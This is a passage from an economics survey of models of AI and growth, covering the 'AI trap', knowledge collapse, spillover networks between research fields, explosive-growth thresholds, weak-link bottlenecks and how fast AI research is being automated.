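Here F and x₀ are constants, a measures the benefit of seeing more knowledge, and b measures the burden of absorbing it. Productivity is low when x is very small or very large and peaks in between. The growth rate of technology is productivity multiplied by the number of researchers.

AI improves at a constant rate m, and the stock of knowledge grows ν times as fast as technology. On a balanced growth path x has to stay constant, so knowledge must grow as fast as AI:

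νg = m, and so g = m/ν

Faster AI therefore always raises long-run growth on this path, even if it makes each researcher less productive.

### The AI trap

Mi and colleagues use the term "AI trap" for a range, just below the peak, in which faster AI lowers research productivity. Researchers in this range would benefit from seeing more knowledge, but faster AI leaves them with less. A planner who chooses how many people do research could prevent this by employing enough researchers to produce more knowledge, but doesn't consider the gain worth the lost output of goods.

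The table shows three economies in which AI progress speeds up from 1 to 1.5 per cent a year and long-run growth rises from 2 to 3 per cent. They differ only in F. The other values are illustrative but meet the model's conditions. Both a and b are 10, ν is 0.5, and the planner discounts future well-being by 4 per cent a year and has an aversion to uneven consumption of 2.

| Starting point | Knowledge reaching researchers (peak = 100) | Research productivity | Share of people in research |
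|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the peak | 78 → 81 | +17% | 67% → 85% |
| In the trap | 90 → 85 | −16% | 33% → 59% |
| Above the peak | 122 → 116 | +20% | 17% → 21% |

In the trap, growth rises only because the planner moves another quarter of the population into research. If the share of people in research stayed at 33 per cent, knowledge would grow more slowly than AI and x would fall. Researchers would become less productive, which would slow knowledge growth further. Within about 43 years, technology growth would be 0.2 per cent instead of 3 per cent. The result that faster AI raises growth therefore depends on a planner who adjusts the research workforce. Mi and colleagues leave market economies to future work.

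The trap may also be rare. With the values above and 2 per cent growth, an economy in the trap has between 25 and 50 per cent of its people in research, far more than any real country. An economy with a constant research share can't settle in the trap. It either moves above the peak, where researchers have too much to read and somewhat faster AI helps them, or ends up with less and less knowledge reaching its researchers.

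The trap exists only because the model assumes that better AI always condenses more. Mi and colleagues choose x = N/A to keep the model tractable, but a researcher who finds a summary too short can usually ask for a longer one. If researchers could choose how much AI condenses, they would keep x at the level where their productivity peaks whenever AI was good enough, and faster AI could never make them less productive. The remaining danger is that researchers who don't know what a summary left out have no reason to ask for more.

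### Growth with fewer readers

Whether growth survives a smaller research workforce depends on which side of the productivity peak the economy is on. The third economy in the table, before AI speeds up, could permanently lose a quarter of its researchers and still return to 2 per cent growth. Knowledge would accumulate more slowly for a time, AI would catch up with it, and the remaining researchers would become more productive because they had less to absorb. But if the research share fell from 17 to below about 11 per cent, researchers could not keep up with AI even at peak productivity.

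The economy in the trap has no such reserve. If half of its researchers left and the share of people in research stayed at that lower level, growth would fall from 2 to 1 per cent at once and to about 0.1 per cent after 55 years. Technology would approach a finite ceiling even as AI kept improving, because AI would keep condensing the same knowledge while people added too little to it.

People are indispensable in both models, but for different reasons. In Wang and Wong's model, AI itself gets worse without them. Mi and colleagues assume that AI improves at the rate m whatever people do, so their model cannot explain how AI could advance without labour. People are necessary in this model because only they can have new ideas. If AI could also do the second stage, growth would no longer depend on how much people can read.

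That premise is already doubtful in some fields. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the share of mathematics preprints that disclosed substantive use of AI rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 14 per cent in August. Substantive use can still mean help with a person's idea, and Mi and colleagues suggest that AI may assist with creative work. But their model applies less as AI does more of that work.

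### Does AI narrow human research?

The worry that AI hides useful knowledge doesn't depend on the exact form of the model. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* summarises a study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) likewise finds that AI-based research concentrates on fewer topics, and that it is more likely to be retracted, except in some fields such as computer science.

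These comparisons are between papers or scientists that also differ in other ways, and some evidence points in the opposite direction. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, study AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on other proteins. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that the spread of language models was associated with scientists exploring more fields. A possible explanation is that AI attracts researchers to areas with plentiful data, and AlphaFold created data where there had been none.

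Competition could narrow research even if AI filters nothing out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose whether to combine similar or very different ideas. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms at first attempt more radical innovations. But it also helps their competitors, so each innovation earns money for less time. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research, firms return to small improvements. Growth can still rise for a while because innovations become more frequent. Unlike the AI trap, this narrowing would remain even if researchers could read as much as they liked.

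### When people stop learning

People can also contribute less while keeping their jobs. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how good advice from AI could reduce what a society knows. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own situation, such as a patient's symptoms. Their effort to understand their own situation also adds a little to general knowledge, which everyone shares. Nobody pays them for that contribution, so they stop making the effort once AI gives them good enough advice about their own case.

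The stock of general knowledge, X, then follows

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + k·E) + v

where E is everyone's total effort, k is how much general knowledge it produces, and v is how much the world changes in each period. Without effort, 1/X rises by v every period, so knowledge shrinks towards zero. Less general knowledge also makes effort less useful, which discourages people further. A complete collapse requires both very accurate advice and people who readily reduce their effort.

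Acemoglu and colleagues assume at first that AI discovers no general knowledge. If it can discover some, knowledge falls to a positive level instead of zero. If AI could fully replace human effort, the argument would no longer hold. They also discuss a model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks. Novices then learn less from experienced colleagues, which can lower long-run growth.

Neither Wang and Wong nor Mi and colleagues allow for this. In Wang and Wong's equation, a worker who accepts whatever AI suggests teaches it as much as one who solves the problem independently. If each worker taught AI a quarter less, AI would deteriorate at Wang and Wong's calibrated rates even with 95 per cent of people in work.

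## How spillovers between research fields change the growth path

AI research depends on other sciences. Chip designers, for example, use discoveries from physics and materials science. Chemists and biologists, in turn, now use AI in their work. The model by Gersbach and colleagues includes only the spillovers from other research to AI. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek work out what happens when fields benefit from each other's research.

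### Two fields that help each other

Let A be the level of AI technology and R the level of technology in all other research. SA and SR are the numbers of researchers in the two fields. Each field has its own idea production function, with an extra factor for the other field's technology:

dA/dt = cA × SA^λ × A^(1−βA) × R^φA

dR/dt = cR × SR^λ × R^(1−βR) × A^φR

The exponents φA and φR, which had a different meaning in the model by Gersbach and colleagues, now measure spillovers. If other research has 1 per cent more technology, AI research advances φA per cent faster, and φR measures the effect of AI technology on other research in the same way. Unlike the spillover from AI developers in the earlier model, these spillovers come from technology itself, so they don't disappear when researchers change jobs.

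Dividing the first equation by A and the second by R gives the growth rates:

gA = cA × SA^λ × A^(−βA) × R^φA

gR = cR × SR^λ × R^(−βR) × A^φR

Suppose the two research workforces grow at rates nA and nR. On a balanced growth path gA and gR are constant, so the growth of the factors on each right-hand side has to cancel out:

λ·nA − βA·gA + φA·gR = 0

λ·nR − βR·gR + φR·gA = 0

These are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

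gA = λ·(βR·nA + φA·nR) / (βA·βR − φA·φR)

gR = λ·(βA·nR + φR·nA) / (βA·βR − φA·φR)

When research workforces grow and both βs are positive, the growth rates are positive and finite only if

βA·βR > φA·φR

To see where this condition comes from, suppose that AI technology rises by 1 per cent. Other research speeds up until its technology is φR/βR per cent higher, at which point the greater difficulty of finding ideas offsets the boost from AI. That gain raises AI technology by φA/βA times as much. The initial 1 per cent gain in AI technology therefore leads to a further gain of (φA·φR)/(βA·βR) per cent. If this number, the strength of the loop, is below 1, each further gain is smaller than the last and their total is finite.

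Almeida and colleagues' condition for explosive growth is the special case in which each spillover exponent equals that field's λ.

The result of Gersbach and colleagues corresponds roughly to φR = 0. If the number of AI researchers is also constant, AI grows at (φA/βA)·gR, so φA/βA has the same role as their exponent q. But in Davidson and colleagues' equations, AI improves only if someone does AI research. If SA is zero, AI stays at the same level however fast other fields advance, because using AI does not in itself improve it.

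### An example with a constant AI workforce

Let βA = 1, βR = 3, φA = 0.5 and λ = 1. The number of AI researchers is constant, and the number of other researchers grows by 1 per cent a year. The table shows how the two long-run growth rates depend on φR, which measures how much AI helps other research.

| φR | Strength of the loop | AI growth | Growth of other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17% | 0.33% |
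| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1% | 2% |
| 6 | 1 | No balanced path | No balanced path |

AI keeps improving in the first three rows even though its own workforce never grows. All the growth ultimately comes from the growing number of people in other research, and the loop multiplies their contribution by 1/(1 − strength). This multiplier is 1.5 in the second row and 6 in the third. It rises slowly at first and then very steeply, so raising φR from 2 to 5 adds nine times as much to AI growth as raising it from 0 to 2.

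At φR = 6 the denominator in both formulas is zero. The growth rates then rise without limit, but so slowly that they eventually double only about every 485 years, and technology remains finite at every date. Above 6 there is no balanced path, and technology in the equations reaches infinity at a finite date. The formulas give negative growth rates in this range, but these do not mean that technology declines.

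AI can keep improving even while its workforce shrinks, provided the decline is slow enough. In the example, the decline must be slower than φA·nR/βR, or about 0.17 per cent a year, whatever the value of φR. With a decline of 0.1 per cent a year and φR = 5, AI still improves by 0.4 per cent a year, although the number of AI researchers falls towards zero, halving about every 700 years. However, the loop amplifies the effect of this decline, which lowers AI growth by 0.6 percentage points at φR = 5 but by only 0.15 points at φR = 2.

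### When no research workforce grows

Davidson and colleagues' main result assumes a constant number of researchers in every field. Growth fades if the spillovers are below the threshold, stays constant only if they are exactly at it, and explodes if they are above it.

For two fields, the result follows from the equations for gA and gR. With constant workforces, gA itself changes at the rate φA·gR − βA·gA, and gR changes at the rate φR·gA − βR·gR. If AI grows much faster than other technology, its growth rate falls relative to the other one, and if it grows much more slowly, the opposite happens. The ratio gA/gR therefore settles at (βR + φA)/(βA + φR). Once it has settled, AI behaves like a single field with

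β = (βA·βR − φA·φR) / (βR + φA)

The sign of this combined β determines the outcome. The next table uses the same parameters as before but keeps both workforces constant. AI initially grows by 2 per cent a year, and the ratio of the two growth rates is already constant.

| φR | Combined β for AI | AI growth after 100 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.7% | Growth fades |
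| 2 | 0.57 | 0.9% | Growth fades |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1.6% | Growth fades slowly |
| 6 | 0 | 2.0% | Grows at 2% for ever |
| 7 | −0.14 | 2.8% | Infinite after 350 years |

In the last row, ideas get harder to find in both AI research and other technology. Progress in either field would slow down if the other stood still, but together they accelerate. Evidence that improvements are getting harder to find within one field therefore can't rule out explosive growth in a group of fields.

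The threshold again matters little over a century. The long-run outcomes at φR = 5 and φR = 7 are opposites, but after 100 years the growth rate is 1.6 per cent at φR = 5 and 2.8 per cent at φR = 7.

Spillovers also make β harder to measure. An economist who ignores them would estimate βA by dividing λ times the growth rate of the AI workforce by the growth rate of AI technology. On a balanced path, the equation for gA implies that this ratio equals βA − φA·gR/gA. If both technologies grow equally fast and the example's values are correct, the estimate would be 0.5 instead of 1, because discoveries in other fields make AI research look easier than it is. A model that used this estimate and also included spillovers would count them twice.

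### From two fields to many

The same steps work for any number of fields. For each field i, the balanced-path equation is

βi·gi = λi·ni + φi1·g1 + φi2·g2 + ...

where φij is the spillover that field i receives from field j. Dividing by βi gives

gi = ri·ni + wi1·g1 + wi2·g2 + ..., with wij = φij/βi

The first term is how fast the field would grow on its own. Each w is the percentage by which one field eventually advances when another advances by 1 per cent.

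All the w values together form a matrix W, with one row for each field that receives help and one column for each field that gives it. If h lists the fields' own growth rates and g their actual ones, the equations become g = h + W × g. The solution is

g = (I − W)^(−1) × h = h + W × h + W² × h + ...

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The first term in the sum is the fields' own growth, the second is the help they give each other directly, the third is the help passed on through one other field, and so on. Economists call (I − W)^(−1) the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who used it to calculate how much steel or coal an economy needs when industries use each other's products.

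The sum is finite only if the contributions shrink from round to round. Whether they do depends on the largest eigenvalue of W, which is the average factor by which W multiplies a set of gains per round over many rounds. If it is below 1, the economy has a balanced path, and growth fades when research workforces are constant. If it is exactly 1, constant workforces can sustain constant growth. If it is above 1, growth explodes. With two fields, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of the loop's strength, because one trip around the loop takes two rounds.

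The next table gives a made-up matrix for three fields. For instance, if materials science advances by 1 per cent, chips eventually advance by 0.8 per cent.

| Field that benefits | From AI | From chips | From materials science |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chips | 0.9 | – | 0.8 |
| Materials science | 0.6 | 0 | – |

Suppose only materials science has a growing workforce, enough on its own to make that field grow by 1 per cent a year. If AI did not help the other fields, chips would grow by 0.8 per cent and AI by 0.4 per cent. With the help in the first column, materials science grows by about 1.8 per cent, chips by 2.6 per cent and AI by 1.3 per cent. The largest eigenvalue in this case is about 0.85.

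Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this theory, draw their models as diagrams with arrows, which makes the calculation easier to follow. They multiply the strengths of the arrows along each loop and add up the results. In the example, the loop from AI to chips and back has a strength of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the loop from AI through materials science and chips has a strength of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. The sum is 0.69, so this feedback multiplies AI's growth by 1/(1 − 0.69), or about 3.2. Growth would explode if the sum exceeded 1. Adding the loops works here because every loop passes through AI, but the eigenvalue is the safer test when some loops don't.

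Only closed loops of spillovers count towards the threshold. If physics contributes to chips and chips contribute to AI, but nothing flows back, the largest eigenvalue is zero however strong the spillovers are. A loop drives only the fields that receive spillovers from it, directly or through other fields. Growth in AI and chips could become explosive together while a field that receives no spillovers from either still depends on its own researchers.

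Like r, the eigenvalue depends only on ratios, so it does not show how quickly an explosion would happen. In the two-field example with φR = 7, making every φ and every β ten times smaller would leave the eigenvalue unchanged but postpone the date of infinite technology from year 350 to year 3,500.

### Networks that rule out an explosion

Economists modelled networks of research fields before Davidson and colleagues did, mostly to work out which fields should get more researchers. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, assume that each field's research draws on a weighted mix of the knowledge in all fields, and that the weights add up to 1. If knowledge in every field doubles, the flow of innovations doubles and the growth rate stays the same. A fixed number of scientists can therefore sustain constant growth. This is Romer's assumption of β = 0 for the network as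 a whole, and it makes the largest eigenvalue exactly 1.

In an *Online Appendix*, Liu and Ma drop this restriction and distinguish the same three cases as Davidson and colleagues, with "explosive growth" when the eigenvalue is above 1. But they use a different equation for how knowledge accumulates:

growth of knowledge = speed × ln(new innovations / existing knowledge)

The logarithm keeps knowledge finite at every date, even without the assumption about the weights. Above the threshold, the growth rate itself still rises exponentially. Below it, with a constant number of scientists, knowledge approaches a ceiling, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' equations it eventually passes any level.

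Liu and Ma chose these assumptions so that they could solve for the best division of scientists between fields. A patient planner puts more scientists into fields whose discoveries help many other fields. In an example in the *Online Appendix*, knowledge flows from an upstream field to a midstream field and then to a downstream one. If the planner's discount rate is a tenth of the speed at which spillovers take effect, the upstream field gets about 30 times as many scientists as the downstream field.

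This advice depends heavily on constant growth. The *Online Appendix* also solves a version in which ideas get harder to find, with a parameter that corresponds to β when λ = 1. At β = 3.1, that version's formula implies that the upstream field should get only 1.7 times as many scientists, because each discovery makes later ones harder and its benefits to other fields fade sooner. The division of scientists does not affect long-run growth in this version, whereas in the main model a better division raises the growth rate permanently.

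Patent records can show which fields help which, but not whether the feedback between them is strong enough to make growth explosive. Using more than 36 million patents, Liu and Ma calculate the share of each field's citations that goes to each other field. Computing and semiconductors are among the most central of the 131 technology classes. Liu and Ma also use differences in the tax treatment of research to test whether the links are causal. They find that innovation in a field responds to earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not in the fields that cite it. This is good evidence that spillovers exist and have a direction. But citation shares add up to 1 by construction, so they can't be used to measure the total strength of the spillovers. Liu and Ma suggest using the number of citations instead, but the constant that determines the eigenvalue would still be unknown.

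Another network model, by Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, avoids an explosion by a different route. They allow any pattern of spillovers between industries, and long-run growth depends on population growth. Because research also uses machines, an economy without spillovers between industries has a balanced path only if, in this notation,

β/λ > α/(1−α)

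where α is the share of machines in both production and research, and β is an average over the industries that make capital goods. With α at one third, r must be below 2. This is the loop from output to research that Aghion and colleagues describe. Ngai and Samaniego study only economies that meet the condition, because American output has grown at a stable rate for over a century. That is a sensible way to explain the past, but it assumes away the possibility that Davidson and colleagues investigate.

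Davidson and colleagues say that the published version of Ngai and Samaniego's model, in *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries* (2011), has constant returns to spillovers, which rules out an explosion for the same reason as in Liu and Ma's model. The 2008 version is closer to Davidson and colleagues' own theory because it ties growth to population.

The 2008 paper also offers some evidence on the strength of the loops. Using American patent citations, Ngai and Samaniego find that spillovers are relatively weak between industries but large between firms in the same industry. If the same is true of AI and other research, the values of φR near the threshold in the two-field example are far too high for an economy where people do the research. Citations miss some spillovers between fields, though, such as a chemist's use of a faster computer.

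Industries may also differ in λ, which the example sets to 1 in both fields. In 2008, Ngai and Samaniego attributed differences in productivity growth mainly to how much each industry can build on earlier knowledge, which in this notation means differences in β. In the discussion paper version of *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries* (2009), they report that this explanation predicts the wrong pattern of research spending. They conclude instead that diminishing returns to research activity matter most, which points to differences in λ.

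### How automation creates new spillovers

Spillovers between human researchers change slowly, but automation can create new ones. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks in a field where people used to do all the research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, the research input becomes

S^(1−f) × (C × A)^f

where S is the number of human researchers, C is compute and A is now the efficiency of AI software. The idea production function raises this input to the power λ, so it now contains the factor A^(λf). A 1 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research in the field by an additional λf per cent, even if the field never used a single idea from AI research before. For example, a biology laboratory benefits from better AI if AI plans its experiments, although the laboratory learns nothing about biology from AI research.

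A laboratory that rents AI pays for it, so part of this effect is not a spillover in the usual sense. But it enters the growth equations as a spillover does, by increasing φ. In AI research, the new factor reduces βA to βA − λf, because each improvement in AI also adds AI researchers.

In the two-field example, φR is initially 0, the number of AI researchers is constant and the number of other researchers grows by 1 per cent a year. If AI then takes over half of the tasks in both fields, βA falls from 1 to 0.5 and φR rises from 0 to 0.5.

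| | AI growth | Growth of other technology |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Half automated, constant compute | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Half automated, compute grows by 10% a year | 14.2% | 4.2% |

If compute is constant, automation lowers the long-run growth of other technology, because half of the research input then grows with AI efficiency at only 0.2 per cent a year, instead of with the workforce at 1 per cent. These long-run rates exclude any one-off gain from automation. If compute grows rapidly, its growth raises growth in both fields through the new links.

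If compute and the number of people are both constant, growth explodes when φA·φR is larger than βA·βR, which here means

0.5 × f > (1 − f) × 3

This requires f to be above six sevenths, or about 86 per cent. If AI takes over only AI research, even complete automation doesn't produce an explosion, because βA falls to exactly zero and no feedback loop runs through other research. Partly automating two fields can therefore produce an explosion when fully automating AI research alone does not.

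### Software, hardware, general research and production

Davidson and colleagues apply the theory to four sectors: AI software, computer hardware, general research and the production of goods. H is the computing power that a dollar buys, G is the level of general technology and Y is output. The automation shares are fA for software research, fH for hardware research, fG for general research and fY for production.

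The amount of AI labour, M, is again software efficiency times compute:

M = A × C

If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on computers, and wear is negligible, compute grows at a rate proportional to H × Y/C. This has the same form as the growth equation of a research field with β = 1, which receives help from hardware and from output. A larger stock makes it harder to grow at the same percentage rate, while cheaper chips and higher output make it easier. In the long run C therefore rises in proportion to H × Y, and AI labour in proportion to

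A × H × Y

Now keep the number of people in each sector constant. In each research field, technology eventually rises by r times the percentage rise in research input, of which AI supplies the fraction f. Output rises with general technology and with the AI labour used in production. On a balanced path the growth rates are therefore

gA = rA·fA·gM

gH = rH·fH·gM

gG = rG·fG·gM

gY = gG + fY·gM

AI labour grows at the sum of gA, gH and gY. Adding them up gives

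gM = (rA·fA + rH·fH + rG·fG + fY)·gM

If the sum in brackets is exactly 1, any constant growth rate satisfies this equation. If it is smaller, each round of growth produces less AI labour than the round before, and growth fades. Growth explodes if

rA·fA + rH·fH + rG·fG + fY > 1

Each term is the strength of one loop.

| Term | The loop |
|---|---|
| rA·fA | Better software → more AI labour → better software |
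| rH·fH | Better chips → more compute → more AI labour → better chips |
| rG·fG | Better general technology → more output → more compute → more AI labour → better general technology |
| fY | More output → more compute → more AI labour → more output |

Several earlier results are special cases. If AI does all software research and nothing else, the condition is rA > 1, which is the threshold in the model of AI as its own research workforce. If AI also does all general research and some production, but software and hardware don't change, the condition becomes rG + fY > 1. This is Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with fY as the returns to accumulable inputs.

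Growth can explode even when every term is below 1. If all four are 0.3, they sum to 1.2 and growth explodes, although people still do a substantial part of the work in production and none of the loops could sustain growth by itself. This result requires that the remaining human tasks do not become a bottleneck, which these equations assume by setting the elasticity to one.

Automation has a larger effect in fields where r is high. Automating another tenth of hardware research adds 0.1 × rH to the sum, so the same step adds twice as much in a field with r = 2 as in one with r = 1. The effect does not depend on how many people AI replaces. Hardware research employs far fewer people than production, but automating it could still bring the economy closer to the threshold.

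The four loops also depend on different kinds of spending. The software loop needs only a fixed stock of computers. A steady budget for new computers is enough for the hardware loop, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. The other two loops work only if spending on computers rises with output. If companies and governments capped that spending, growth would explode only if rA·fA + rH·fH were above 1.

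General technology has a larger effect if production also uses ordinary machines, because part of the extra output is then invested in more machines. If ordinary machines supply a share α of the inputs to production, and fY is AI's share of the remaining tasks, the third term becomes rG·fG/(1−α). The condition also leaves out ideas that flow directly from one field to another, such as physics that chip designers use. These flows would lower the threshold further, unless the estimates of r already include their effect.

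An explosion in AI would not necessarily raise output. If AI did no general research and no production (fG = fY = 0), software and hardware could still improve explosively, but the extra AI labour would only design better software and chips. With a constant human workforce, output would stay constant. If AI did even a small share of production, output would rise too, but much more slowly at first. With fY = 0.05 and general technology unchanged, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise output by about 41 per cent.

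## Scarce human tasks and scarce computing power as limits

In the equations for networks of research fields, more AI labour can make up for a shortage of people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a stronger assumption in some models, that research effort is a single quantity. This assumption implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research also needs human judgement, or computing power for experiments, each addition of AI labour contributes less than the one before. Growth can then fade even though people do only a small part of the work.

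### A ceiling on what machines can add

Economists usually describe such limits with a constant-elasticity function. For human input H and machine input M, research effort is

R = (w × H^ρ + (1−w) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here w is the weight of human tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. As σ approaches 1, the function turns into H^w × M^(1−w), the form behind the earlier explosion conditions. If σ is above 1, either input can raise R without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the machine term shrinks to zero as M grows, and R can never exceed

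H × w^(−σ/(1−σ))

Suppose human tasks have a weight of 0.1 and the elasticity is 0.5, so that ρ = −1 and

R = 1/(0.1/H + 0.9/M)

If both inputs start at 1, R is also 1. A hundredfold increase in machine input raises R to 9.2, and an unlimited amount raises it to 10. With the same weight, this ceiling is 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3 and 1,000 at 0.75.

With such a ceiling, growth can accelerate at first and then stall. In the earlier case of λ = 1 and β = 0.8, growth explodes when AI does all the research. If human tasks instead have a weight of 0.1, and machine input rises in proportion to AI efficiency, growth still explodes with an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the growth rate peaks at 4.5 per cent above its initial level, when efficiency has risen 2.25-fold. By the time efficiency has risen a hundredfold, the growth rate is 77 per cent below its initial level.

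Cunningham and colleagues caution that an acceleration that sustains itself at one moment may not last, because the feedback weakens when another input becomes scarce. The inputs they name are human labour, data, and the computing power used to train AI, run it and do experiments.

### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They describe tasks as "weak links" because those that are essential but hard to improve hold back total output. Their argument builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. As these sectors' products become cheap, people spend a growing part of their income on things that have not.

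Automation therefore affects incomes in two opposing ways. Machines earn more when they take over more tasks, but each task they perform becomes cheaper as machines become more plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of machine income to labour income is

(share of tasks done by machines / share done by people)² × L/K

where L is labour and K is capital, in units that do equal amounts of a task. If machines do 90 per cent of tasks and there is 162 times as much capital as labour, people do a tenth of the tasks and earn two thirds of the income. If machines do 99 per cent, labour still earns two thirds when there is about 19,600 times as much capital. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy that moves along such a path for ever. People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but their share of income stays at around two thirds.

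American data show a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in private businesses in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. Computers' share of income has also fallen, from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

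An elasticity between tasks below one predicts this, and Jones and Tonetti set it to 0.3. They also rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, which also reflect firms' ability to automate new tasks when machines become cheaper. Most of this evidence comes from the production of goods and services, so it tells us less about research.

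### What past automation suggests about future growth

If tasks are weak links, better machines help most when they take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the rest would have limited output.

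The figure depends on a measure of automation that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and to judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. On this measure, machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation was actually half as fast, that minimum gap falls to 0.1 points, and their data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. The elasticity matters less. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the share of lost growth would still be at least 57 per cent.

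They also estimate the gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of today's tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 0.9 per cent at 0.3. For cognitive work that accounts for a third of output, the gain is about 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3. But this calculation assumes that displaced workers do no other work. If the rest of output were divided equally between capital and other labour, and displaced workers were just as productive in the remaining jobs, the gain would be 48 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any new technology that the machines might invent.

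Jones and Tonetti add research in a simulation. Output funds research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. In the slow version, machines improve at the pace seen in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

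Their paper is marked preliminary, and the numbers have already changed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presents a newer run in which growth in the fast version reaches 13 per cent by 2040. In a working paper of the same title, Jones concludes that growth cannot accelerate much until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

The long run depends on the last few per cent of tasks. The table shows what happens in the slow version.

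| Tasks that only people can do | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent, for ever | 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | 19% a year |
| None after some date | Explosive |

The three paths are practically indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so data from that period could not show which one the economy was on. The 19 per cent in the middle row also requires population growth of 1 per cent a year. It comes from the formula

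growth = F × n/(1−F)

where n is population growth and F, the strength of all the feedback together, is 0.95. With a constant population, growth would fade even as people's share of tasks approached zero. The result is also very sensitive to F. At 0.9 long-run growth would be 9 per cent, and above 1 it would be explosive.

The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that the elasticity no longer matters once the remaining weak links aren't human labour. It predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. Growth also becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines can do everything, so the disagreement is mainly about when that will happen. The post offers little evidence for its timing, and even once machines can do everything, a low elasticity could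 still slow growth if energy or materials became scarce.

### How fast automation has to be

Each newly automated task raises the limit on research effort. Davidson and colleagues respond to the weak-links argument by saying that growth can still be explosive if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli derives the required speed for AI research.

Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do, and L the number of researchers. If machines are plentiful, all researchers work on the human tasks, and research effort can reach at most

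L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, this is 100 times what the same researchers could achieve without machines. This exceeds the tenfold ceiling in the first example because automation lets people concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks.

If h shrinks at rate x, the ceiling rises at x/(1−σ). Technology can keep growing at rate g only if research effort rises at g/r, where r is λ/β. An explosion therefore requires

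x > (1−σ) × g/r

With r = 1.25 and σ = 0.5, each doubling of technology has to reduce the human share by more than 24 per cent, for example from 10 to below 7.6 per cent. The threshold rises to 32 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, and to 43 per cent if machines can't make up for missing human work at all. Automation also has to speed up as progress does, because a fixed yearly pace (constant x) leads only to constant growth.

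With β = 3.1 and σ = 0.3, a constant number of researchers could sustain economy-wide productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year, the American average since 1950, only if the human share of research tasks shrank by about 2.6 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share of tasks in private business shrank by 1.7 per cent a year. That figure covers business tasks rather than research tasks, but it suggests that automation at its past pace could not have replaced the growth in the number of researchers.

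Automation of AI research seems to be much faster. Tadepalli estimates its pace from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. On METR's tasks, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

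Together, these figures imply that better software alone reduces the human share of AI research by about 69 per cent a year. To judge whether this is enough, Tadepalli uses as a benchmark the growth in research staff that accompanied recent progress, about 2.4-fold a year. By that benchmark, the human share has to shrink by 28 per cent a year at an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, or by 45 per cent at 0.3, so automation is fast enough in both cases.

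This comparison probably makes the race look easier than it is. Tadepalli infers how research work divides into short and long tasks from the 96 tasks that METR uses, which are all tasks on which METR could time people. The result also assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI, but deciding which research direction is promising may take a person only an hour and still be among the last tasks that AI can do well.

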